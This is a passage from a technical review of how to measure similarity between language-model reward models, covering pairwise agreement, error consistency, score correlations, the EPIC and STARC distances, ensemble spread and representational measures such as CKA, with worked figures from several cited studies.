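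These differences can distort raw agreement in either direction. On RewardBench's "Chat Hard" pairs, the raw Llama reward model was right 53.7% of the time and the first-stage Tulu one 70.8%. The two can therefore agree on at most 82.9% of these pairs, which limits their error consistency to about 0.65. On the easier "Chat" pairs, their accuracies were 93.9% and 95.3%, so they must agree on at least 89.2%. The accuracies alone would produce much of the contrast in agreement between the two sets, but someone who looked only at agreement might conclude that the starting checkpoint matters only for hard conversations.

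The study has some limits as a controlled comparison. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each base model and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, as a developer would, so training was not identical across models. They also used only one fairly small dataset, so some of the differences might shrink with more data.

A between-base gap in kappa is easiest to interpret when the base models lead to similar accuracies. Otherwise the experimenter should report the accuracies next to the gap. Kappa estimates are also more precise with more test pairs. Klein and colleagues simulated two classifiers with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that 400 test items gave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so all of RewardBench would give an interval about 0.07 wide. This interval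 covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, and the choice of seeds and base models adds more.

### When disagreement equals test error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers twice on the same data with different seeds, and found that the two networks disagreed at a rate close to the error rate of either one. With 10,000 training images, networks that differed only in their initial weights were wrong on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

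They prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the runs taken together are calibrated. For a reward model retrained many times, this means that among all test pairs where a share q of the runs prefer the first response, human judges preferred the first response in a share q of the pairs. For example, a response that 70% of runs prefer should be the labelled winner 70% of the time. Jordan's variance formula depends on the same assumption.

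The proof for two options is short. Take all pairs with a given q. Two runs disagree if one picks the first response and the other the second, which has probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

The first response is the labelled winner in a share q of these pairs, and a run gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. The second response is the winner in the rest, and a run gets those wrong with probability q. A run's error rate against the labels is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the rate at which two runs disagree. Since the two rates are equal for every q, they are equal over the whole test set. When calibration is imperfect, they differ by at most the calibration error, which Jiang and colleagues define as a weighted average of the departures from calibration.

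If the condition held at every data size, same-base agreement would simply equal accuracy. A rise in agreement from 70% to 80% would then mean that the models had become more accurate, and nothing else. The chance correction would not fix this. Putting agreement equal to a into the formula for kappa gives

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{2a},$$

which rises from 0.29 at an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.38 at 0.80. So even chance-corrected agreement can grow with the amount of data when the models differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

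The assumption is doubtful for human preferences, as the section on noise explained, and should become more doubtful with more data. If 70% of people prefer the first response in a pair, every run should learn to pick it given enough data. The runs will then agree on all such pairs while getting 30% of the labels wrong. As preference data grow, agreement between runs from the same base should therefore keep rising after accuracy has reached the limit set by disagreement among people.

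Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the condition is so strong that the conclusion follows almost immediately. They also found that calibration gets worse as networks disagree more, and that checking it on new data requires the labels the method was meant to avoid. Two reward models that agree on unlabelled pairs may both be accurate or may share the same mistakes.

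### Comparing runs item by item

Researchers were counting disagreements between fine-tuned language models before they did so for reward models. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT ten times at each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy varied between the 50 models of each size by only 0.2 or 0.3 points (one standard deviation), but individual answers varied much more:

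| Size of BERT | Error rate | Disagreement, same pretraining seed | Disagreement, different pretraining seeds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 7.2% | 10.7% | 3.5 |
| Small | 23.2% | 7.2% | 10.7% | 3.5 |
| Medium | 21.1% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 2.7 |
| Base | 18.7% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 2.1 |
| Large | 16.1% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 1.5 |

Disagreement is far below the error rate at every model size, so the equality that Jiang and colleagues found does not hold here. From the smallest model to the largest, error falls by more than nine points, while disagreement between fine-tuning seeds rises.

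The table also shows why same-base pairs are necessary. With one fine-tuning run per pretraining run, Zhong and colleagues would have seen only that disagreement fell from 10.7% to 10.1%. Most of that disagreement comes from fine-tuning, but the part that the pretraining seed adds falls by more than half. The seed's part still falls after correction for accuracy, from about 0.09 to 0.06 in kappa. The comparison varies model size and not the amount of fine-tuning data, so it does not show that more data would have the same effect.

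Noise from fine-tuning seeds can easily be mistaken for a real difference between models. Zhong and colleagues found that one Large model was better than one Base model on 7% of items and worse on 4.5%, but two Base models with different fine-tuning seeds already differ on about 8%.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Agreement between runs ranged from 67.6% to 98.1% on the classification tasks. It tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. For a task called CB, they report an average accuracy of 98.8% and an average agreement of 91.6%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because agreement cannot be lower than 97.6% at that accuracy.

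### Near-ties and the long tail

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, Anthropic's set of conversations with human preference labels, and shuffled the order each time. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, then took the mean and standard deviation of this difference over the ten models. The mean was below zero on about a quarter of the pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher.

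Many of those labels are probably wrong. Wang and colleagues compared the human labels on validation pairs with GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly opposed it, and on 95.6% of the 500 where they most strongly supported it. Where the models' mean preference was near zero, agreement was 54.4%. GPT-4 makes mistakes too, but this pattern suggests that many of the shared errors counted by error consistency would be cases where the models correctly disagreed with a bad label.

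The standard deviations had a long tail. The models gave most pairs similar score differences, but on a minority they varied widely. It would be natural to assume that these are the pairs whose winner changes from run to run, but some of Wang and colleagues' own examples point the other way:

| Prompt | Mean score difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 |
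| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 |

The address request has the largest spread, but its mean is nine standard deviations from zero, so practically every run would prefer the refusal. For the running routine, both responses are short questions about what the user wants. The ten models gave them nearly equal scores with little spread, yet about half of all runs would prefer each one. More generally, the standard deviation was largest for pairs with strongly positive or negative means. At least part of the long tail therefore consists of pairs where the models prefer the same response and differ only in how much higher they score it.

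A new score layer alone can produce some of this variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten score layers trained on the same frozen Gemma network with the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. Their score differences on RewardBench pairs still varied from layer to layer.

Near-ties pull agreement towards 50%, whether or not the two reward models share a base model. If the gap between same-base and cross-base agreement is 10 points on other preference pairs and zero on near-ties, a test set that is half near-ties will show a gap of 5 points. Very easy preference pairs also shrink the gap, because every model gets them right. Agreement therefore depends on the test set as well as the models.

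Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise yes-or-no agreement because it ignores how far apart the models' probabilities are. Two models that give an option probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as disagreeing, while two that give it 0.99 and 0.51 count as agreeing. The paper proposes a version of error consistency that replaces observed agreement with the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

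A reward model's score differences can be converted into such probabilities, but the scale of the scores then matters again. The new measure also gives two identical models only 50% observed agreement on a near-tie. A simpler fix is to group the pairs by the size of the score difference and report agreement for each group. The experimenter should base the groups on score differences from separate training runs, so that noise in the models being compared does not affect which pairs count as close.

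### Pairs unlike the training data

Models usually disagree more on unfamiliar material, and the gap between base models can grow too. In Sellam and colleagues' experiment, the gap due to the pretraining seed nearly doubled on examples designed to defeat shortcuts. Eisenstein and colleagues found something similar in 25 reward models, which had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary validation pairs but diverged on text from trained policies, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. Testing on a held-out set from the same source as the training data can therefore miss most of the effect.

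The noise floor on unfamiliar pairs depends on what the fine-tuning seed changes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports on 450 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 and OPT, two older language models. When the runs started from different random output layers, both accuracy and agreement fell on unfamiliar text, by roughly similar amounts. When the runs differed only in data order, accuracy still fell, but agreement stayed nearly as high as on familiar text. Networks trained from scratch did not show this contrast, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that every source of randomness had about the same effect.

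If the same holds for reward models, shuffling the data alone will make same-base pairs look too similar on unfamiliar text. This will inflate the measured gap between bases, because ordinary variation from the score layer will appear only in the cross-base pairs. The noise estimate from Wang and colleagues' ten models may be too low for this reason. To be safe, an experimenter should vary both the score layer and the data order in the same-base runs.

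### What the between-base gap shows

If several reward models are trained from each base model, their agreement rates can show whether the choice of base model has a reproducible effect. For example, two reward models might agree on 84% of held-out preference pairs when they share a base model and 75% when they don't. If the uncertainty is small enough, this difference shows that the choice among those base models changes which responses the reward models prefer.

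It is harder to judge whether the effect lasts. When two models both have accuracy a, their agreement must lie between 2a − 1 and 1, so the gap between same-base and cross-base agreement can be at most 2(1 − a). That is 60 points at an accuracy of 0.70 and 20 points at 0.90. The gap may therefore shrink as data grow only because higher accuracy lowers its maximum. Error consistency allows for this. When all the models have the same accuracy, the gap in error consistency is the raw gap divided by 2a(1 − a), so a raw gap of 4 points becomes 0.095 at an accuracy of 0.70 and 0.125 at 0.80.

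The gap can also grow while the base models' influence stays the same. Suppose the models' score differences follow a joint normal distribution and the two responses in each pair are in random order. Two models whose score differences have a correlation r will then agree on a share

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

of the pairs. Applied to the three invented cases in the section on noise, this gives:

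| Case | Base part | Seed part | Same-base agreement | Cross-base agreement | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.12 | 84.2% | 74.7% | 9.6 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 91.0% | 78.5% | 12.5 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.16 | 81.7% | 78.5% | 3.3 |

Cases A and B have the same base part, but the gap is about three points larger in B because B has less seed noise. The gap does distinguish B from C, but to track the size of an effect across datasets, an experimenter would need the scores as well as the winner of each pair.

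The agreement rate also doesn't show whether disagreements consistently favour one kind of response. If Llama-based and Gemma-based models disagree on 2% of pairs because of their starting points, this adds the same two points to their disagreement whether the Llama-based models always favour the response about personal success or favour a different kind of response each time. Christian and colleagues found a consistent difference, with Llama-based models leaning towards words about agency and Gemma-based models towards words about communion. Two reward models could differ in this way and still agree on nearly every held-out pair if few of those pairs involve a choice between such values.

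## Score correlation and distances between reward functions

Pairwise agreement treats small and large score differences the same. A correlation compares two reward models over a whole set of responses, and some correlations also account for the size of the score differences.

Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two models' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when one model's scores are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, so shifting all of a model's scores equally or rescaling them by a positive factor does not change the correlation. However, a few extreme scores can dominate it.

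Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It ignores how far apart the scores are and depends only on their order.

Kendall's tau also depends only on order. It is the share of response pairs that the two models put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

$$\tau = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1,$$

so a tau of 0.55 means that the models order 77.5% of pairs the same way.

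If model A scores three responses 0, 1 and 2, and model B scores them 0, 1 and 10, the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.91. Best-of-n would pick the same response with either model, so a rank correlation suits that use. In RLHF, the gaps between scores also matter. The ideal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e raised to the power r/λ, where r is the response's score and λ is the weight of the penalty, so model B would favour the third response far more strongly than model A would.

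### Correlations within each prompt

Suppose model A scores three responses to one prompt 1, 2 and 3, and three responses to another prompt 11, 12 and 13. Model B scores the same responses 3, 2 and 1 for the first prompt, and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. The two models rank the responses to each prompt in opposite orders. But if we pool all six responses, the Pearson correlation is 0.95, the Spearman correlation is 0.54 and Kendall's tau is 0.20.

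The pooled figures are positive because both models score the second prompt's responses about ten points higher. That difference is part of the free constant C(x), which affects neither best-of-n nor RLHF. Adding the same large, prompt-specific constants to both models' scores can push the pooled Pearson correlation arbitrarily close to 1. Adding them to one model's scores and subtracting them from the other's can push it towards −1.

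*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) reports the same problem in a simulated task where a point moves along a line. Correlating the total rewards of whole episodes put two reward functions 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they always lead to the same best behaviour. The gap arose because the episodes began in different states, and each starting state has its own free constant, just as each prompt does.

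Pooling could also create a gap between same-base and cross-base pairs when their correlations within prompts are the same. Suppose the prompt constants account for half the variance in every model's scores, and all pairs of models have a correlation of 0.80 within prompts. If the constants have a correlation of 0.90 in same-base pairs and 0.40 in cross-base pairs, the pooled correlations are 0.85 and 0.60, and the gap of 0.25 comes entirely from the constants. It might recur with every new fine-tuning seed if models from the same base model tend to start with similar constants.

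The simplest remedy is to subtract each model's mean score for a prompt from all its scores for that prompt, and only then pool. With two responses per prompt, this gives

$$\rho = \frac{\sum d_A d_B}{\sqrt{\sum d_A^2 \, \sum d_B^2}},$$

where d_A and d_B are the two models' score differences for a prompt. It doesn't matter which response comes first, because swapping them reverses both signs. An ordinary Pearson correlation of the differences subtracts the mean difference first, so it does depend on the order, and the experimenter should randomise it.

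Another option is to calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results. This suits rank correlations, but it gives near-ties as much weight as clear differences, and it hides differences in scale between prompts. Suppose model B's score gaps are ten times model A's on coding prompts and equal to them on poetry prompts. Every within-prompt correlation is 1, but if a policy gets slightly better at code and slightly worse at poetry, its average score may rise under model B and fall under model A.

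### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' own solution is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. They designed it for agents that take many actions in a row. In such tasks, one can add a bonus for entering a state and charge for leaving it without changing the best behaviour. This is "potential shaping", and it changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and γ discounts later rewards. EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward with

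$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where a is the action, and capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions.

For a chatbot that gives one response, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and nothing follows. Setting γ to zero leaves

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[r(x,Y)\big].$$

This is the score minus the mean score for that prompt, the same correction as before. The only shaping left is C(x), a number that depends on the prompt.

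EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ of the corrected scores and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as a pseudometric, meaning it can be zero for two reward functions that assign different values.

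The random actions need to be chosen carefully. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's averages require scores for situations unlike the training data, where a learned reward function is inaccurate. If responses were drawn without regard to the prompt, a reward model might have to score a soup recipe as an answer to a tax question. It is better to average over responses that a policy might give to the prompt.

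Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, generalise the method to a family of distances with three steps:

1. Remove the differences that cannot affect which policy is better.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, to remove the scale.
3. Take an ordinary distance between the two results.

The STARC paper gives a simple way to do the first step, which for a single response amounts to subtracting the average score of some chosen policy's responses to the prompt. It also shows that EPIC has the same structure. After the first two steps, each model's scores form a vector of length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2ρ, so half the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is the EPIC formula. STARC also removes differences that depend on which state comes next, but a single response has no next state. If EPIC and this version of STARC use the same responses and weights,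 the EPIC distance is therefore half the STARC distance.

A theorem that Skalse and colleagues cite states exactly what is free. Translated to single responses, two reward models rank all policies identically if and only if

$$r_B(x,y) = \lambda\, r_A(x,y) + C(x)$$

for some positive λ. The constant may vary with the prompt but the scale may not, which is another reason to pool centred scores instead of averaging correlations.

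### What the regret bounds require

Training a policy with each reward model and comparing the results can miss differences between the models. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks C above B. A policy trained on it still chooses A, so the mistake affects its choice only when A is unavailable. A distance between the learned reward function and the user's would reveal the mistake even when A is available.

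Distances also come with mathematical guarantees about policies. Regret is the score that a policy loses, as measured by model A, because its developer optimised model B instead. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit, which for a single response becomes

$$\text{regret} \le 16\,K\,\lVert r_A \rVert\, D.$$

Here ‖r_A‖ is the typical size of model A's scores. K describes how well the test distribution covers the responses of a policy optimised for either model. Such a policy must give no response more than K times its probability in the test distribution.

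With realistic numbers, this limit rules out very little. If the scores are scaled so that ‖r_A‖ is 1, and coverage is perfect, so that K is 1, then D must be below 1/16 to guarantee a regret below one standard deviation. That requires a correlation above 0.992, which even the same-base pairs in the noise section's invented cases don't reach. K is also likely to be huge in practice. If an optimised policy always gives a response that makes up one in 10,000 of the test responses to its prompt, K is at least 10,000.

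Gleave and colleagues point out that EPIC has no matching lower bound on regret. Two reward models could be far apart because they disagree about bad responses that no trained policy would give.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret for all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. They also argue that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret. But their theorem assumes that the distance gives some weight to every possible response, and a test set of a few thousand responses gives zero weight to nearly all of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an estimate from a sample, only to an ideal distance that nobody can calculate for a language model.

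An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how much the test distribution matters. In a simulated maze, they compared several reward functions with the true one, including a deliberately misleading one called Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal.

| | Distance from true reward, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture of both | Return of a policy trained on it |
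|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. With data from random or expert movement, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences did, though it led to a far worse policy. Only a mixture of the two kinds of movement visited the misleading spot often enough to reveal the problem. Similarly, two reward models could correlate highly on ordinary responses but disagree about a rare kind that a policy would learn to produce.

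### Every token, ten reward models

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", to find the answers each model rated best and worst. Four of the models started from Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six from versions of Llama 3, which have about 128,000. Because there is a single prompt, each model's scores have only one free constant, which doesn't affect a plain rank correlation.

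Kendall's tau was positive for all 45 pairs of models but varied widely. The same paper also tested the models on about 7,500 things and ideas from a website where visitors vote on which of two ranks higher. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The average tau between a reward model and the website's human ranking was 0.29, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of only about 65% of pairs.

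To explain the pattern of correlations between models on the one-word question, Christian and colleagues ran a regression with four predictors:

- whether the two reward models share a base model,
- whether they share a developer,
- how similar they are in size, and
- how close they are on the leaderboard of RewardBench, calculated as 1 / (1 + difference in rank).

Each predictor on its own was significantly associated with the correlations. In a regression with all four, closeness in rank accounted for most of what the others had explained. The best regression kept only closeness in rank (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05), and explained 80% of the variance. If the coefficients are in units of tau, sharing a base model adds only about 2.5 percentage points of agreement between two models at a given distance in rank.

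In their 2026 paper, however, Christian and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that base model accounts for over a quarter of the variance (an R² of 0.27). Both figures can be correct, because the 0.27 apparently describes base model on its own and the other figure describes what it adds once rank is in the regression. For example, if rank alone explained 79% of the variance, base model alone 27%, and the two together 80%, then base model would add only one percentage point to what rank explains, and its other 26 points would overlap with rank.

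In this set of models, closeness in rank overlaps heavily with base model family. The reward models in places 2, 3 and 5 on the leaderboard all started from Gemma, those in places 10, 11 and 12 from Llama 3.1, and those in places 17, 19 and 20 from other Llama versions. Every pair within three places of each other belongs to the same family. Malik and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that the base model also helps to determine rank, so controlling for rank may remove part of the effect that the regression is meant to measure.

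Rank may also have done so well because of the diagonal of the correlation table, where each model's correlation with itself is 1. The paper does not mention whether the regression excluded the diagonal. If it didn't, rank had a built-in advantage, because closeness in rank is 1 on the diagonal and never above 0.5 elsewhere, whereas the other predictors also equal 1 for many pairs of different models.

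The 27% figure refers to variation in the correlations between pairs, not variation in the scores. If every same-base pair had a correlation of 0.79 and every cross-base pair 0.78, base model would explain 100% of the variance in the correlations but only 1% of the variance in scores.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the base model from noise. Each reward model is a single run, and many differ in preference data and training method as well as base model. The 45 correlations come from ten models, so an ordinary regression gives p-values that are too small. Four of the ten models can be labelled "Gemma" in 210 ways, so a test that shuffled these labels could not give a p-value below about 0.005. The paper reports one below 0.001 for base model.

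Token rankings can change considerably even within a single training run. In their later experiments, Christian and colleagues saved copies of the reward models they were training and compared each copy's token ranking with the final one. After 4,000 of 9,578 steps, tau was about 0.85 for the Gemma-based model and 0.75 for the Llama-based one, which means the Llama-based model reversed the order of about one token pair in eight by the end of training. These copies share their initial weights and data order, so they don't provide a noise floor, but they suggest that a correlation of 0.75 between two different models would be hard to interpret without repeated runs.

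High correlations can also be hard to interpret. In eight of the ten public models, more common English words got higher scores on the one-word question, and in five this held after the researchers controlled for whether words were positive or negative. They suspect that the pattern comes from pretraining. If so, reward models from different base models may agree partly because all language models are pretrained on similar text, and not because they learned the same thing from preference data.

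### Giving more weight to the best responses

Most tokens are implausible answers to any question. Gemma and Llama share about 85,500 tokens. If 1,000 of these were plausible answers, only about one token pair in 7,300 would contain two plausible answers. Kendall's tau over the whole vocabulary therefore mostly measures whether two models rank implausible answers in the same order. In one Llama-based model, many of the lowest-ranked tokens were fragments of computer code, whereas a Gemma-based model from the same developer ranked words about violence lowest. This difference would not affect a chatbot's choice between two plausible answers.

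Including bad responses can hide an effect of the base model. In case A of the section on noise, the shared part of the scores has a variance of 0.70, the base part 0.18 and the seed part 0.12. Adding nonsense responses that all the models score low could raise the variance of the shared part to 2.70 and leave the other two unchanged. Keeping only good responses could instead lower the variance of the shared part to 0.20.

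| Test responses | Same-base correlation | Cross-base correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With nonsense added | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Original | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Good responses only | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

All three rows use the same reward models, but the cross-base correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.80 to 0.53 even after correcting for seed noise. A correlation always depends on the set of responses as well as the two models.

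Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It compares the two models' top choices, then their top two, top three and so on, and records the share of tokens that appear in both lists. It then averages these shares, giving each a weight that is a fixed fraction of the one before. With a fraction of 0.9, the first ten comparisons carry 65% of the weight. Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that this measure and Spearman correlation gave results highly consistent with Kendall's tau, so the general pattern among the ten models doesn't seem to depend on how they ordered tokens lower down the list.

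For best-of-n there is a more direct choice of weights. A response that scores higher than a fraction F of the policy's responses has a chance of winning proportional to F^(n−1). With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile is about 6,700 times as likely to win as one at the median. Weighting the responses in this way makes the correlation depend on those that selection would actually produce. (Training a policy changes which responses are common, and rank correlation can fall as it does so.)

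If responses are selected for their high scores under model A, some will be included only because A scored them too high. Model B won't share all of these errors, so the two models will look less alike than they are. The effect may be stronger for pairs with different base models, because models trained from the same base share more of their errors. It is safer to choose or weight the responses using separate reward models that cover every base model in the comparison, and to use the same weights for all pairs.

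### Ensembles that share one base model

Some researchers train several reward models from one base model and treat the spread of their scores as a sign of uncertainty. In an early example, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied a language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random score layer, and trained all of each copy's weights on its own random half of the preference data. The copies were meant to disagree where they were likely to be wrong.

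To test this, Gleave and Irving needed to know the right answers, so they trained one reward model on all their human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained the ensemble on labels drawn from those predictions. The Spearman correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was at most 0.36. Using the spread to decide which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing them at random.

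The researchers suspected that the copies were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models. The model of scores in the section on noise shows why this is plausible. All the copies share the base part u, so it cancels when we compare their scores, however large it is. If the base model leads every copy to overrate the same response, the spread of their scores is small even though the error is large. The researchers did not use a second pretrained model to test this explanation, but Eisenstein and colleagues later found extra divergence between pretraining seeds, which fits it.

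The ten score layers in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* share the frozen network of a complete Gemma-based reward model, not just a base model. One of the ten is that model's original score layer. The researchers attached the other nine beside it and trained all ten together on the same batches. The layers contain 20,480 of the model's roughly two billion weights. Because the network and data order are the same for every layer, the spread between layers can reflect only their starting weights, which in the original layer's case were already trained.

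For the preferred responses in RewardBench, the variance between the ten scores was large, averaging more than 4. Since the score differences within pairs varied too, the paper concludes that the layers learned meaningfully different preferences. The paper is right that a constant added to all of one layer's scores cannot explain the varying differences, but a difference in scale could, since doubling every score in a layer changes every difference without changing any ranking. Correlations between the layers' scores would have distinguished the two explanations, but the paper reports only variances.

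Unfinished training may explain much of the spread. When the network is frozen, the score is a linear function of fixed inputs, so the Bradley-Terry loss has no separate local minima where different layers could get stuck. With enough training, all ten layers should make the same predictions on the training comparisons. But they trained for only 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and declined. The optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by only about 0.01 in total, while random starting weights in a layer of this width are typically about 0.02 in size. The layers probably still had much of their initial randomness when training stopped.

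With a spread of this kind, a new seed would produce different disagreements and longer training would shrink them. The spread is also a poor estimate of the noise floor for complete reward models, because their other weights can change too and may converge to different values.

### Separating the base model from the seed

With several runs from each base model, correlations can separate the two influences. Some measures do this more cleanly than others, as the three invented cases from the section on noise show. The table gives the between-base gap for each measure, assuming that scores within each prompt follow a joint normal distribution. For the distances, the gap is the cross-base value minus the same-base value.

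| Case | Base part | Seed part | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | EPIC distance | Squared EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Cases A and B have the same base part, so a good measure should give them the same gap. Pearson correlation does this exactly, and Spearman correlation does it very nearly. Kendall's tau does not, because its gap is always twice the gap in pairwise agreement and grows when seed noise falls. The EPIC distance has the same problem because it takes a square root. Squaring the distances before averaging and subtracting them fixes this and makes the gap exactly half the base part.

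Pearson correlation of centred scores is therefore the best measure here of the size of a base model's effect, with Spearman correlation as a check against extreme values. A correlation gap clearly larger than shuffled base-model labels would give is evidence of a reproducible effect. The correlation gap is better suited than the agreement gap to comparing small and large preference datasets, because its ceiling doesn't automatically fall as accuracy rises. The test responses have to stay the same throughout, since changing them can triple the gap or cut it to a third.

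None of the studies in this section provides such a gap, because the ten public reward models cover two families but include no repeated runs, and the ensembles include repeated runs from only one base model. Like agreement, correlation cannot show which kind of response a difference favours.

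## Similarity of internal representations

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes functional measures, which compare models' outputs, from representational measures, which compare their hidden states. Pairwise agreement and score correlation are functional. A representational measure might reveal differences between two reward models that don't affect scores on the test set but would affect scores on other inputs.

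To compare hidden states, an experimenter gives both models the same n responses and records each model's hidden state for each response, usually at the final token. This produces a table X for one model and a table Y for the other, with a row for each response and a column for each entry of the hidden state. Comparing the tables column by column is meaningless when the base models differ, because the tables may have different numbers of columns, and column 17 in a Llama-based model does not correspond to column 17 in a Gemma-based one.

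### Centred kernel alignment

The most popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. It avoids the column problem by comparing relationships between rows. If two responses have similar hidden states in one model, do they also have similar hidden states in the other? The usual version, linear CKA, takes four steps:

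1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in both X and Y.
2. For every two responses, take the dot product of their hidden states. This gives an n × n table for each model, XXᵀ and YYᵀ.
3. Multiply the two n × n tables entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the size of each table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A shorter formula gives the same result:

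$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the size of a table as defined in step 4. CKA runs from 0 to 1. If each hidden state had only one entry, CKA would be the squared Pearson correlation.

CKA stays the same if we rotate or reflect all of a model's hidden states, reorder their entries, multiply them all by one number or add the same vector to each. It changes if we stretch the hidden states in only one direction. Directions with more variance also get much more weight in CKA. If hidden states spread ten times as far in one direction as in another, the wider direction has 100 times the variance and up to 10,000 times the weight.

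### Other measures

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Stretching X or Y along any direction doesn't change the result. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives every model the same result when the hidden state has at least as many entries as there are test examples. With hidden states of 4,000 entries, the 2,985 preferred responses in RewardBench would be too few to compare models using CCA.

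Representational similarity analysis comes from neuroscience. Researchers there use it to compare how brain regions respond to the same stimuli (*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, 2025). It correlates two tables of similarities between stimuli, so it is closely related to CKA. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one model's hidden states to fit the other's as closely as possible.

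Model stitching is closer to a functional test. The experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained connector, and checks how well the combination performs. This takes a lot of compute because each pair of models needs its own connector. Stitching and CKA can give different results. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes image networks in which further training changed the later layers only slightly according to CKA but severely according to stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) says that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike a drop in accuracy.

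### Tests of reliability

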